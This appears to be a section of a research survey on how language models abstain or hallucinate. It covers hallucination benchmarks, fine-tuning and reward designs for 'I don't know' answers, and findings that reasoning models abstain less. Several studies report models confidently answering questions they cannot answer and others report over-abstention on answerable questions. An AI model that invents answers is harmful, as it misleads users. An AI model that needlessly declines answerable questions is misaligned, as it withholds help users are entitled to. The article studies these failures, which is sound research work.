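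Both datasets label a question as unanswerable for everyone, an approach that AbstentionBench later extended to more kinds of question. They don't show whether a model declines answerable questions that it would get wrong. SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, tests this. All its questions have a single short answer, and a grader marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* says the ideal model gets as many questions right as possible while giving few wrong answers. The o1 models, OpenAI's first reasoning models, declined more questions than the GPT-4o models did. But SimpleQA results were often reported mainly as accuracy, which doesn't distinguish wrong answers from abstentions.

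### The three scores of AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark that Artificial Analysis introduced in November 2025, penalizes errors in its main score. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and engineering, and the humanities and social sciences (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then removed or rewrote those that were ambiguous or depended on a particular document. For example, it rejected a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified. The developers also tested the questions on models from many companies to make sure they were difficult.

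The models answer without web search or other tools. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident and says that abstaining is better than being wrong. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorts the replies into four groups. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply saying the model isn't certain counts as not attempted.

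If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted questions, and N is their total, then

accuracy = c / N,

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a),

net score = 100 × (c − i) / N.

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that aren't correct. The net score, which Jackson and colleagues call the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer lowers the score as much as a right answer raises it, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model has more than a 50% chance of being right.

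The table applies the three formulas to invented models that each answer 100 questions, with no partially correct answers. Models A and B have equal accuracy.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 54 | 6 | 40% | 54/60 = 90% | −14 |
| B | 40 | 15 | 45 | 40% | 15/60 = 25% | 25 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 98 | 1% | 1/99 = 1% | 0 |

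Accuracy doesn't distinguish A from B, although A gives more than three times as many wrong answers. The hallucination rate does, but it ranks C first even though C declines almost every question. This rate doesn't penalize over-abstention, because withholding a right answer adds only to the denominator and so lowers the rate. The net score ranks B first, but it also ranks C above A. Whether C is preferable to A depends on how much harm the 54 errors would do.

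On 16 September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only about a billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, at 1%. By definition, the other 99% of its responses that weren't correct must have been abstentions or partial answers. A model that small can hardly know the answers to most expert-level questions, so it probably declined nearly all of them.

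The net score has a similar problem. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth among the 36 models they tested in 2025. The most cautious model they tested still attempted 42% of the questions.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

At launch, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score, 4.8, with an accuracy of 36%. Grok 4 and GPT-5 were more accurate, at 39%, but had hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, 26%, but its accuracy was only 16%.

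The three measures are linked, which helps in reading these results. If A is accuracy and H is the hallucination rate, both as fractions, wrong answers make up H(1 − A) of all responses, so

net score = 100 × [A − H(1 − A)].

For Claude 4.5 Haiku this gives about −6. Despite its low hallucination rate, it gave more wrong answers than right ones.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the benchmark with version 1.1. The table shows leading scores from *AA-Omniscience v1.1* on 1 November. An asterisk marks a figure calculated from the others with the formula above.

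| Model and setting | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | about 59%* | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 68% | about 69%* | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (High) | below 50%* | 4% | 46 or less |

Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, Claude Fable 5.1 the best accuracy and Gemini 4 Argon the lowest hallucination rate. Argon was not among the three highest net scores, the lowest of which was 46, so its accuracy was below 50% despite its low hallucination rate. Some of the questions it didn't answer correctly may be over-abstentions, but the scores can't show how many of them it would have got right.

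Claude Fable 5.1 gives about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions, and Gemini 4 Carbon gives about 5. Fable would score higher than Carbon only if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about half a point. At a penalty of 3 points, Fable would score about 2 and Carbon about 45. A user who can easily check the answers might reasonably prefer Fable.

The best net score has risen from 4.8 to 54 in a year, but the questions have changed. Version 1.1 removed saturated questions, which had become too easy to separate the models. Artificial Analysis says that most models score lower as a result and that this doesn't mean they have become worse. In September 2026, before the change, the best score was 44, for GPT-6 Astra. Comparing 4.8 with 44 is safer than comparing it with November's 54, and still shows a large improvement.

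Models could also improve their scores by training on the 10% of questions that the company has published. So far there is little sign of this. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991, and the average difference was 0.2 points.

AA-Omniscience covers only part of the problem. All its questions have definite answers, so a model could score well and still accept the false premise about Orwell and *Tom Sawyer*. Each question also stands alone and needs only a short answer.

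### Long conversations

*HalluHard* (2026) tests longer conversations, in which a model may build on its own earlier mistakes. It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and coding. The models must cite sources for their factual claims, and a judging system searches the web and reads the sources to check whether they support the claims. The best system tested, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, still had a hallucination rate of about 30%.

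HalluHard's hallucination rate isn't comparable with those in AA-Omniscience, because HalluHard checks the claims within a reply, while AA-Omniscience divides wrong answers by all responses that aren't correct. In a long reply, a model can leave out a detail it is unsure of without writing "I don't know". Scoring this caution requires checking both that the claims are supported and that the reply still contains what the user needs.

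## Training models to answer "I don't know"

Developers can also train the model itself to abstain, without using a separate detector. The simplest approach is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example questions paired with the right replies. For abstention, the right reply depends on what the model knows. "I don't know" is the right reply to the question about Adam Kalai's birthday if the model never learned the date, but training a model that did learn it to give this reply would teach it to abstain too often. Researchers therefore have to build the training data from the answers of the model they are training.

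### R-Tuning

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, do this in four steps:

1. Give the model every question in an ordinary training set and record one answer to each.
2. Put the question in a "certain" set if the answer matches the reference answer, and in an "uncertain" set otherwise.
3. Write a new training example containing the question, the reference answer, a prompt asking whether the model is sure, and the reply "I am sure" or "I am unsure".
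4. Fine-tune the model on these examples.

If the model names Paris as the capital of France and Sydney as the capital of Australia, the new examples pair the correct answers, "Paris" and "Canberra", with "I am sure" and "I am unsure" respectively. After training, the model answers a question and the system then asks it whether it is sure. The probability of its reply contributes to a confidence score.

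Zhang, Diao and colleagues trained models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters on half the subjects in a dataset and tested them on both halves. They measured average precision, which is 100% if the model gives every right answer a higher confidence than every wrong one. For the largest model, the table compares R-Tuning with ordinary fine-tuning on the reference answers. ParaRel is a set of factual questions.

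| Test questions | Ordinary fine-tuning | R-Tuning |
|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, training subjects | 94.0% | 94.4% |
| ParaRel, new subjects | 64.1% | 77.3% |
| MMLU, training subjects | 51.9% | 68.9% |
| MMLU, new subjects | 67.4% | 77.4% |

The smaller models gave less consistent results. R-Tuning did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on new ParaRel subjects with the 7-billion-parameter model (74.6% against 78.1%) and slightly worse on new MMLU subjects with the smallest model.

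The R-Tuned models also declined 87–99% of the questions in three sets of unanswerable questions, while models with ordinary fine-tuning declined 1–35%. Because all the questions were unanswerable, the test can't show whether a model also declines questions it could answer.

R-Tuning checks only one answer per question, so it labels a lucky guess "I am sure". A second version samples ten answers to each question and labels the half of the questions whose answers have the highest entropy as uncertain. It had higher average precision than the first version in all six ParaRel tests but only two of the six MMLU tests. In all twelve tests, it also did better than a model with ordinary fine-tuning that sampled ten answers to each test question and used their agreement as its confidence. Training on uncertainty can therefore replace some of the sampling that a consistency check needs for each new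 question.

### Deciding what counts as known

*Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern et al., 2023) and *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng, Sun et al., 2024) both sample ten answers to each trivia question and replace the answers to unknown questions with a fixed refusal. In one version, Yang and colleagues count a question as known if at least one of the ten answers is right, while Cheng and colleagues normally require all ten to be right. If a model answers a question correctly five times out of ten, the first rule trains it to answer and the second trains it to decline.

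Yang and colleagues also tried two methods that make fuller use of the share of right answers. One adds a statement of confidence to the answers to known questions. The other makes ten training examples from each question, keeping every right answer and replacing every wrong one with a refusal, so a question the model got right nine times out of ten would contribute nine answers and one refusal.

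Llama 2 Chat 13B was trained on 8,000 questions and evaluated with two scores. The prudence score is the share of questions the trained model declines, among those that neither it nor the original model answers correctly. The over-conservativeness score is the share it declines among those the original model answers correctly. The table gives the results on new trivia questions, in percent.

| Method | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | Accuracy |
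|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 0 | 73.7 |
| A prompt that allows "I don't know" | 33.8 | 12.5 | 64.7 |
| Training, one right answer in ten counts as known | 47.7 | 9.9 | 71.3 |
| The same, with confidence in words | 58.9 | 10.7 | 73.3 |
| Training, each of the ten answers used separately | 67.7 | 15.9 | 68.9 |

The most prudent model was also the most over-conservative. On a new set of questions, taken from Google searches, its prudence stayed at 65% but its over-conservativeness rose to 24%. The model that stated its confidence in words was less over-conservative, at 14%, but also less prudent, at 51%. Both models therefore kept much of their ability to decline new questions they couldn't answer, though they also declined more questions that the original model could answer.

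An easier test used 1,000 questions about scientific papers published in 2023, which the model could not have learned about, and 1,000 questions whose answers it had very likely learned. The most prudent model declined to answer 86% of the first set and 9% of the second. But a model could do well by declining every question about a recent paper, so the Google questions are better evidence of transfer.

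Cheng and colleagues trained Llama 2 Chat 7B, which at best handled 79% of the test questions correctly, answering the known ones and declining the unknown ones. This figure partly hides over-abstention. Under the ten-out-of-ten rule, a question the model would get right nine times in ten counts as unknown, so declining it counts as a success.

Even by that rule, supervised fine-tuning made the model decline questions it knew. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one, reduced the problem. For questions the model knew, Cheng and colleagues paired a right answer with "I don't know" as the worse response. For unknown questions, "I don't know" was the better response and a wrong answer the worse one. The pairs may have helped because they show the model that a refusal can be a mistake, which supervised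 fine-tuning never does.

Models can easily learn a refusal with fixed wording as a habit. *Rejection Improves Reliability* (2024) reports that supervised fine-tuning for honesty often generalises poorly. In an extreme example from *TruthRL* (2025), Wei, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on factual questions, using "I don't know" as the answer whenever all 256 sampled answers were wrong, and then tested it on school mathematics. They call this baseline R-Tuning, although the original R-Tuning adds "I am unsure" to the reference answer instead of replacing it. Before fine-tuning, the model solved 83% of the problems. Afterwards, it declined 91% and solved 2%.

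The model may have learned more than a style of refusal, though. Fine-tuning on the reference answers without any refusals also cut accuracy on these problems to 16%. Training on short answers probably stopped the model from writing out its working, so it may have lost the ability to solve many of the problems it declined.

### Training on unfamiliar facts

Fine-tuning on correct answers can make a model less reliable. Gekhman and colleagues found in a 2024 paper, which Yang and colleagues cite, that fine-tuning a model on facts it has not already learned encourages hallucination. Suppose a model has never learned Kalai's birthday. Training it on the right date may teach it that date, but it also teaches the model to give a specific date when it has no basis for one. The model can then do the same with other people's birthdays.

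An experiment by Yang and colleagues fits this explanation. They trained two models on the same 8,000 questions, about a quarter of which the original model didn't know. For those questions, one model was trained to refuse and the other to give the correct answer. They then tested both on the 1,000 questions the original model was very likely to know, all of which it had answered correctly. The model trained on refusals got 95.9% right, compared with 87.7% for the other. The two training sets differed only in their replies to unfamiliar questions, so those replies probably caused most of the gap in accuracy.

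Wei and colleagues saw a larger effect with Llama 3.1 8B. Fine-tuning on reference answers raised the share of wrong answers from 53% to 75%, on average across four sets of factual questions. About 15 of the 22 extra percentage points came from questions the model had previously declined to answer, and the rest from a fall in correct answers from 32% to 25%.

A potential weakness of R-Tuning is that it keeps the reference answer even for uncertain questions. A model that would have answered "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital still learns to produce "Canberra", although it also learns to add that it is unsure. Replacing the answer with a refusal avoids this, but the refusal label is correct only for what the model knew when the researchers sampled its answers.

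### Rewarding abstention

Reinforcement learning doesn't need a fixed label for each question. The model writes its own answers during training, a checker scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Wei and colleagues use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same question and compares each reward with the group's average. The advantage of answer i is

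A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / sd(r),

where r_i is its reward and sd is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one.

The study compares two rewards. The binary reward gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including an abstention. The three-valued reward differs only in giving 0 for an abstention. The table applies both to an invented group of four answers about the capital of Australia.

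| Answer | Binary reward | Advantage | Three-valued reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 1 | 1.73 | 1 | 1.51 |
| I don't know | −1 | −0.58 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Sydney | −1 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.90 |
| Melbourne | −1 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.90 |

Training with the binary reward discourages "I don't know" exactly as much as "Sydney", while the three-valued reward slightly encourages abstention because the group contains more wrong answers than right ones. If the model had answered "Perth" instead of "Canberra", all four binary rewards would be −1 and the model would learn nothing from the group. The three-valued reward would give "I don't know" an advantage of 1.73.

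An abstention scores above the group's average whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones. Answering therefore earns more on average than abstaining when the model has more than a 50% chance of being right, the same threshold as in AA-Omniscience's net score. If an abstention scores *a* instead of 0, the threshold becomes (1 + *a*)/2.

Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with and without retrieved documents. The table gives Llama's results on CRAG with documents. The last column is right answers minus wrong answers, which the researchers call the truthfulness score.

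| Method | Right | Wrong | Declined | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 5.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% | 1.4 |
| Fine-tuning with "I don't know" labels | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% | 15.2 |
| Binary reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 20.8 |
| Three-valued reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 |

Compared with the binary reward, the three-valued reward lowered accuracy by about 4 points and the rate of wrong answers by 20 points. Raising the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0.5 increased the share of questions the model declined from 15.4% to 33.7% and reduced the share it got wrong from 26.9% to 15.8%.

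Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best training reward for an abstention because it gives the highest truthfulness score. But that score also counts an abstention as 0, which favours a model trained with the same value. If an abstention were worth half a point in the test, the model trained with 0.5 would score 51.6 and the one trained with 0 would score 49.2, so the best reward depends on how much the developer values an abstention.

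Wei and colleagues also tried adding labels for what the model knew before training. The model earned 1 point for abstaining on questions it had got wrong in all 256 samples. This lowered truthfulness on CRAG from 37.2 to 32.7. They suggest that the fixed labels became outdated as the model's knowledge changed during training.

The skill transferred fairly well. On average across CRAG and three other sets of factual questions, the three-valued reward reduced wrong answers from 54% to 19% with documents and from 53% to 21% without them. The trained model solved 85% of school mathematics problems and declined only 3%, so it hadn't learned to refuse all unfamiliar kinds of question.

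However, some of the improvement had little to do with abstaining. On CRAG questions that ask the model to compare things, such as which of two is larger, wrong answers fell from 40% to 17%, mostly because the model answered more questions correctly. Abstentions rose only from 11% to 15%.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train the model to state a confidence with each answer instead of choosing between an answer and "I don't know". The reward is

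R = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. The second term is the Brier score, so the model loses points for being confident and wrong or doubtful and right.

Suppose an answer has a probability p of being right. The average reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)².

The squared difference (q − p)² is zero only when q equals p, so the model gets the highest average reward by stating its true chance of being right. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% earns 0.49 on average, and stating 95% earns 0.43. When the stated confidence is accurate, the average reward is p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

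Both terms are necessary because a model trained only on the Brier score could get a perfect result by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score, another common measure of probability forecasts, can reintroduce this problem because its penalties have no upper limit. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would then score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence would score 0.

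Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. The table compares their reward with the usual correctness reward on HotpotQA and on six other datasets covering trivia, science, common sense and mathematics.

| Model | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Six other datasets: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
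|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, with a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, the combined reward nearly eliminated calibration error and lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point. On the other datasets, the AUROC hardly changed but the calibration error rose to 0.21, which Damani and colleagues acknowledge is still high. An abstention threshold chosen on HotpotQA might therefore not suit new subjects.

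Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward rather than from the short analysis of its uncertainty that the trained model wrote before stating its confidence. When Damani and colleagues told the model to skip the analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09. Asking the model trained on correctness alone to write such an analysis reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

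### Questions about time

A model can learn to recognise missing information in one type of question without learning the limits of its own knowledge. In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) study questions whose answers depend on dates. When they asked GPT-4o who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967, it named Pierre Fabre, although she had no spouse in those years.

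One approach first fine-tuned small models on worked solutions from OpenAI's o1 that reached the right answer, then trained them further with GRPO. Correctly replying "No Answer" earned a reward of 1. Answering an answerable question earned up to 2, with 1 point for matching the reference answer exactly and up to 1 for sharing words with it. Declining an answerable question or answering an unanswerable one earned nothing.

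A model with 1.5 billion parameters beat GPT-4o on exact matches by 3.46% on the easier half of the TimeQA dataset and 5.80% on the harder half. Reinforcement learning also improved the detection of unanswerable questions by 20% compared with supervised fine-tuning alone. However, Zhou and colleagues report that both kinds of training risked making models overconfident.

The reward explains part of this risk. If the passage contains an answer that the model can't work out, declining scores 0, while a guess scores at least 0 and may get partial credit for overlapping words. The model can therefore learn to decline when the passage lacks the answer, but the reward gives it no incentive to decline when the answer is there and it can't find it. TimeQA also supplied the training questions, so the gains on TimeQA don't show that the skill transfers to other subjects.

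### Comparing lines of reasoning

In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that training on refusals teaches a model to refuse in familiar situations but not to judge its own reasoning. Their method shows the model two solutions to a mathematics problem, along with the correct answer, and trains it to explain which is more trustworthy. The training includes no examples of abstention.

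The researchers sampled solutions to 8,556 problems from three sizes of Qwen3. Some pairs of solutions contained a right answer from a smaller model and a wrong one from a larger model, so that the student model couldn't rely on favoring the more capable model. A much larger Qwen3 model compared each pair eight times, and the researchers kept the pair if at least five judgments agreed. The student was trained on about 70,000 comparisons, then given ordinary mathematics training.

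Compared with mathematics training alone, this raised a 14-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score by 2.2 points and its F1 on AbstentionBench by 5.6 points. AbstentionBench covers many subjects outside mathematics and the training included no refusals, so the AbstentionBench gain is unlikely to come from a memorised style of refusal.

The effect is modest. With a 32-billion-parameter model and no reinforcement learning, F1 was 66.0 after the comparisons and 64.9 after supervised mathematics training alone. The model still abstained on only 52% of the questions where it should have. A prompt that explicitly allowed abstention raised its F1 to 73.9, a larger gain than the comparisons provided.

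### Training for accuracy and abstaining afterwards

If models trained to abstain also become better at answering, a lower error rate doesn't show that they have become better at recognising what they don't know. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, preprint, October 2026) separates the two effects by comparing methods at the same coverage.

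Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. After training, it declines 30 questions, 24 of which it used to get wrong. Among the 70 it answers, it corrects 8 old errors and makes 2 new ones. That leaves 40 − 24 − 8 + 2 = 10 errors, or 14% of its answers. In general, the error rate at coverage k is

r = e/k − G_answer − ((1 − k)/k) × G_decline,

where e is the original error rate, G_answer is the net number of corrected answers as a share of the questions answered, and G_decline is the share of declined questions that the original model got wrong. In the example, G_answer is 6/70 and G_decline is 24/30.

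Zhang, Wang and colleagues applied this to the three-valued reward from *TruthRL*, using three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. On average, the original models would have given wrong answers to 84.3% of the questions that the trained models declined. Using semantic entropy to decline the same share of questions, without training, gave 84.6%. The trained models had lower error rates because they answered better, with an average G_answer of 5.1%.

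The researchers therefore propose training a model for accuracy alone, with the binary reward, and using a separate confidence score to decide when to abstain. They call this Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select (TAPS). The table gives average error rates on answered questions. The last two columns give the error rates when a probe is used to decline the same share of questions as the model trained to abstain in that row. UCPO is a reinforcement learning method that adjusts the reward for abstaining during training.

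| Method of training to abstain | Error rate of that method | Original model with a probe | TAPS with a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, abstention worth 0 | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

TAPS clearly beat R-Tuning and UCPO, but its lead over TruthRL was small and uneven. Across three values of the abstention reward, TAPS had a lower error rate than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons. Most of its average advantage came from Qwen3-8B, and TruthRL did slightly better on average on the other two models.

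The stronger argument for TAPS is that a developer can change its coverage by moving a threshold, whereas a model trained to abstain has to be retrained. Even retraining may not change coverage much. Changing TruthRL's abstention reward from −0.5 to 0.5 moved coverage by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine tests. Wei and colleagues had found that the same change moved coverage by about 18 points on CRAG, but their model was given retrieved documents. One possible reason for the small effect is that if every answer in a GRPO group is "I don't know", all the rewards are equal and every advantage is 0, so training on that group does not push the model to start answering again.

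TAPS still has to learn which answers to decline, because its probe needs answers labelled right or wrong. Accuracy training also weakened some of Llama's own confidence signals, including semantic entropy, so Zhang, Wang and colleagues refitted the probe afterwards. Kossen and colleagues found that probes trained on correctness lose accuracy on new tasks, which could also limit TAPS. The three datasets consist of ordinary factual questions with reference answers, so they don't test whether TAPS would decline a question with a false premise.

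## Reasoning models and unanswerable questions

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. Developers often train them through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a checker rewards the model when its final answer matches a known solution. Working through a question step by step could help a model notice that a fact is missing. But if every training problem has a solution, declining to answer never earns a reward, so the model could also learn to answer every question.

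In June 2025, Kirichenko and colleagues reported that two reasoning models abstained less often than the ordinary chatbots they came from, even on mathematics and science. Their benchmark, AbstentionBench, is the main source for the claim that reasoning makes abstention worse.

### The design of AbstentionBench

AbstentionBench combines 20 datasets that cover the six kinds of question described earlier. It has over 35,000 unanswerable questions by the researchers' count, and it includes answerable ones for comparison.

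Few existing datasets tested abstention on mathematics and science, so Kirichenko and colleagues made three from GSM8K (school mathematics), GPQA (science) and the mathematics questions in MMLU. A program found problems that give background before the final question, kept each original and added a copy without the background. For example, "A baker makes 40 loaves and sells 28. How many are left?" would become "How many are left?" The researchers also added UMWP, an existing set of word problems that others had altered to make them unanswerable.

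Deleting all the background from a question can make it obvious that information is missing. Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 91% of the shortened GSM8K questions, but on only 70% of those from MMLU and 53% of those from GPQA. MMLU and GPQA are multiple-choice, so a model can still pick a letter when the background is missing.

Llama 3.1 8B is also the judge of whether each reply is an abstention. The researchers checked it by labelling 300 replies from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B by hand, using half to adjust the judge and half to test it. The judge matched their labels 88% of the time and caught 83% of the abstentions. Using GPT-4o as the judge raised agreement only to 89%. The check included no replies from reasoning models and none of the mathematics and science datasets, so the judge may be less accurate on the comparisons that matter most here. The judge's prompt also states whether the question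 calls for abstention, which could bias its decisions on borderline replies.

The main measure is abstention recall, which is how often a model abstains when it should. Precision was close to 100% for most models on most datasets, so they rarely abstained when they should have answered.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on a small set of questions with unknowable answers to nearly zero on medical questions without the patient's details. Larger models did hardly any better. Llama 3.1's average recall across the datasets was 66% with 8 billion parameters, 64% with 70 billion and 68% with 405 billion.

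### Recall before and after reasoning training

Two of the reasoning models are modified versions of ordinary chatbots in the benchmark, so each can be compared directly with the original. DeepSeek R1 Distill comes from Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 comes from Qwen2.5 32B.

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill | 81% | 46% |
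| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 | 80% | 43% |

The researchers describe this as an average drop of 24%. Judging by the table, they mean percentage points, since recall fell by 20 points in one pair and 28 in the other. The losses are about 30% and 39% of the original recall. Recall also fell on the mathematics and science datasets, where the reasoning models often made up the missing background and then solved the resulting problem.

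Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers released a version after each stage of training (supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLVR).

| Stage | 8B model: accuracy | 8B model: recall | 70B model: accuracy | 70B model: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42% | 44% | 50% | 49% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 65% | 43% | 70% | 57% |
| After DPO | 74% | 53% | 79% | 67% |
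| After RLVR | 75% | 51% | 79% | 66% |

Recall fell by only one or two points after RLVR, much less than the drops of 20 and 28. DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1 learned to reason from worked solutions rather than through RLVR of their own. AbstentionBench is therefore weak evidence that reinforcement learning itself causes the large drops.

Tülu's score on questions whose background lacks a key fact also fell sharply during supervised fine-tuning, though the average doesn't show this. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning data contained few such questions. The data did include training questions from CoCoNot, one of the benchmark's sources, so Tülu's scores on some other kinds of question may be too high.

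### Longer working

The researchers capped s1.1's reasoning at limits from 512 to 4,096 tokens. More reasoning made it more accurate on answerable questions, but recall didn't improve on the shortened GSM8K questions and got worse on UMWP. DeepSeek R1 Distill followed a similar pattern on the GPQA and MMLU questions, but on the easier sets it often stopped before reaching the shortest limit. The weights stay the same in this test, so the extra reasoning itself seems to cause some of the harm in these models.

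OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. Users can set its reasoning effort, though OpenAI doesn't disclose what the setting changes.

| Reasoning effort | GPQA recall | GSM8K recall | MMLU mathematics recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 63% | 96% | 71% |
| Medium | 78% | 95% | 70% |
| High | 60% | 95% | 68% |

Only the GPQA figures change much, and they rise before they fall. Across all the datasets, o1 had a recall of 66%, close to GPT-4o's 69% and far above that of the two open reasoning models. Training a model to reason therefore doesn't necessarily make it abstain much less.

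The open models' reasoning often included doubts, but they still gave a definite answer. When the judge read the reasoning as well as the answer, recall rose but precision fell, because the reasoning also included doubts about questions the models could answer. The model s1.1 was trained to write "Wait" and criticise its own steps, so doubt in its reasoning isn't good evidence that the question has a flaw.

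The test procedure may also have affected these results. The researchers allowed the model 4,000 tokens of reasoning, then added text such as "Final Answer:" to make it answer. That wording might have led a model to give a definite answer when it would otherwise have gone on to question the problem.

A system prompt, meaning instructions the model receives before the user's question, raised recall for both ordinary and reasoning models with little loss of precision. The instructions were to reply "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient and to ask for clarification when a question was unclear or rested on a wrong assumption. The models could evidently abstain more often than they did by default, but Kirichenko and colleagues still doubt that a prompt would fix what they regard as an inability to reason about uncertainty.

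### Practice problems that all have answers

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested reinforcement learning more directly by measuring refusals before and after training. They trained four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, all with known answers. In every prompt, they instructed the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know. All four models refused fewer unanswerable questions after training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, refused 30% of UMWP problems before training and 8% afterwards.

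The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones. They had OpenAI's o3-mini edit ordinary problems in one of five ways, such as deleting a key condition, making one vague or removing the question itself. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and found that about 87% of the edits had worked. The reward was 1 for correctly answering an answerable problem or refusing an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise.

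Suppose a model believes that a problem is unanswerable with probability b, and would solve it with probability p if it is answerable. Refusing earns b on average, while answering earns (1 − b)p. Refusing is therefore better when

b > p / (1 + p).

If p is 0.7, the model should refuse once b exceeds 0.41. In ordinary training every problem has an answer, so b is effectively 0 and refusing is never better than answering. Unlike the three-valued rewards in the previous section, a reward like this also does not reward the model for abstaining on an answerable problem that is too hard for it.

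In the table, the first figure in each cell comes from ordinary reinforcement learning and the second from training with 10% unanswerable problems. SUM is the researchers' own set of altered problems, and AMC is a mathematics competition.

| Model | UMWP refused | SUM refused | SelfAware refused | GSM8K accuracy | AMC accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 73% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
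| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 2% → 90% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 79% | 0% → 75% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 0% → 1% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

Three of the four models learned to refuse most of the unanswerable problems. The smallest learned to do so only when at least 30% of the training problems were unanswerable. Larger shares of unanswerable problems reduced accuracy more. With half the training problems unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy fell from about 55% to 45%.

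Song and colleagues found that training on mathematics also raised refusals on SelfAware's factual questions, and they conclude that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge. But they used only SelfAware's unanswerable questions, so a model that had learned to refuse every factual question would score 100%. The scoring also counted only the exact reply "I don't know" in a required format, so a reply that explained the flaw in other words would not count as a refusal.

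### Noticing a flaw and answering anyway

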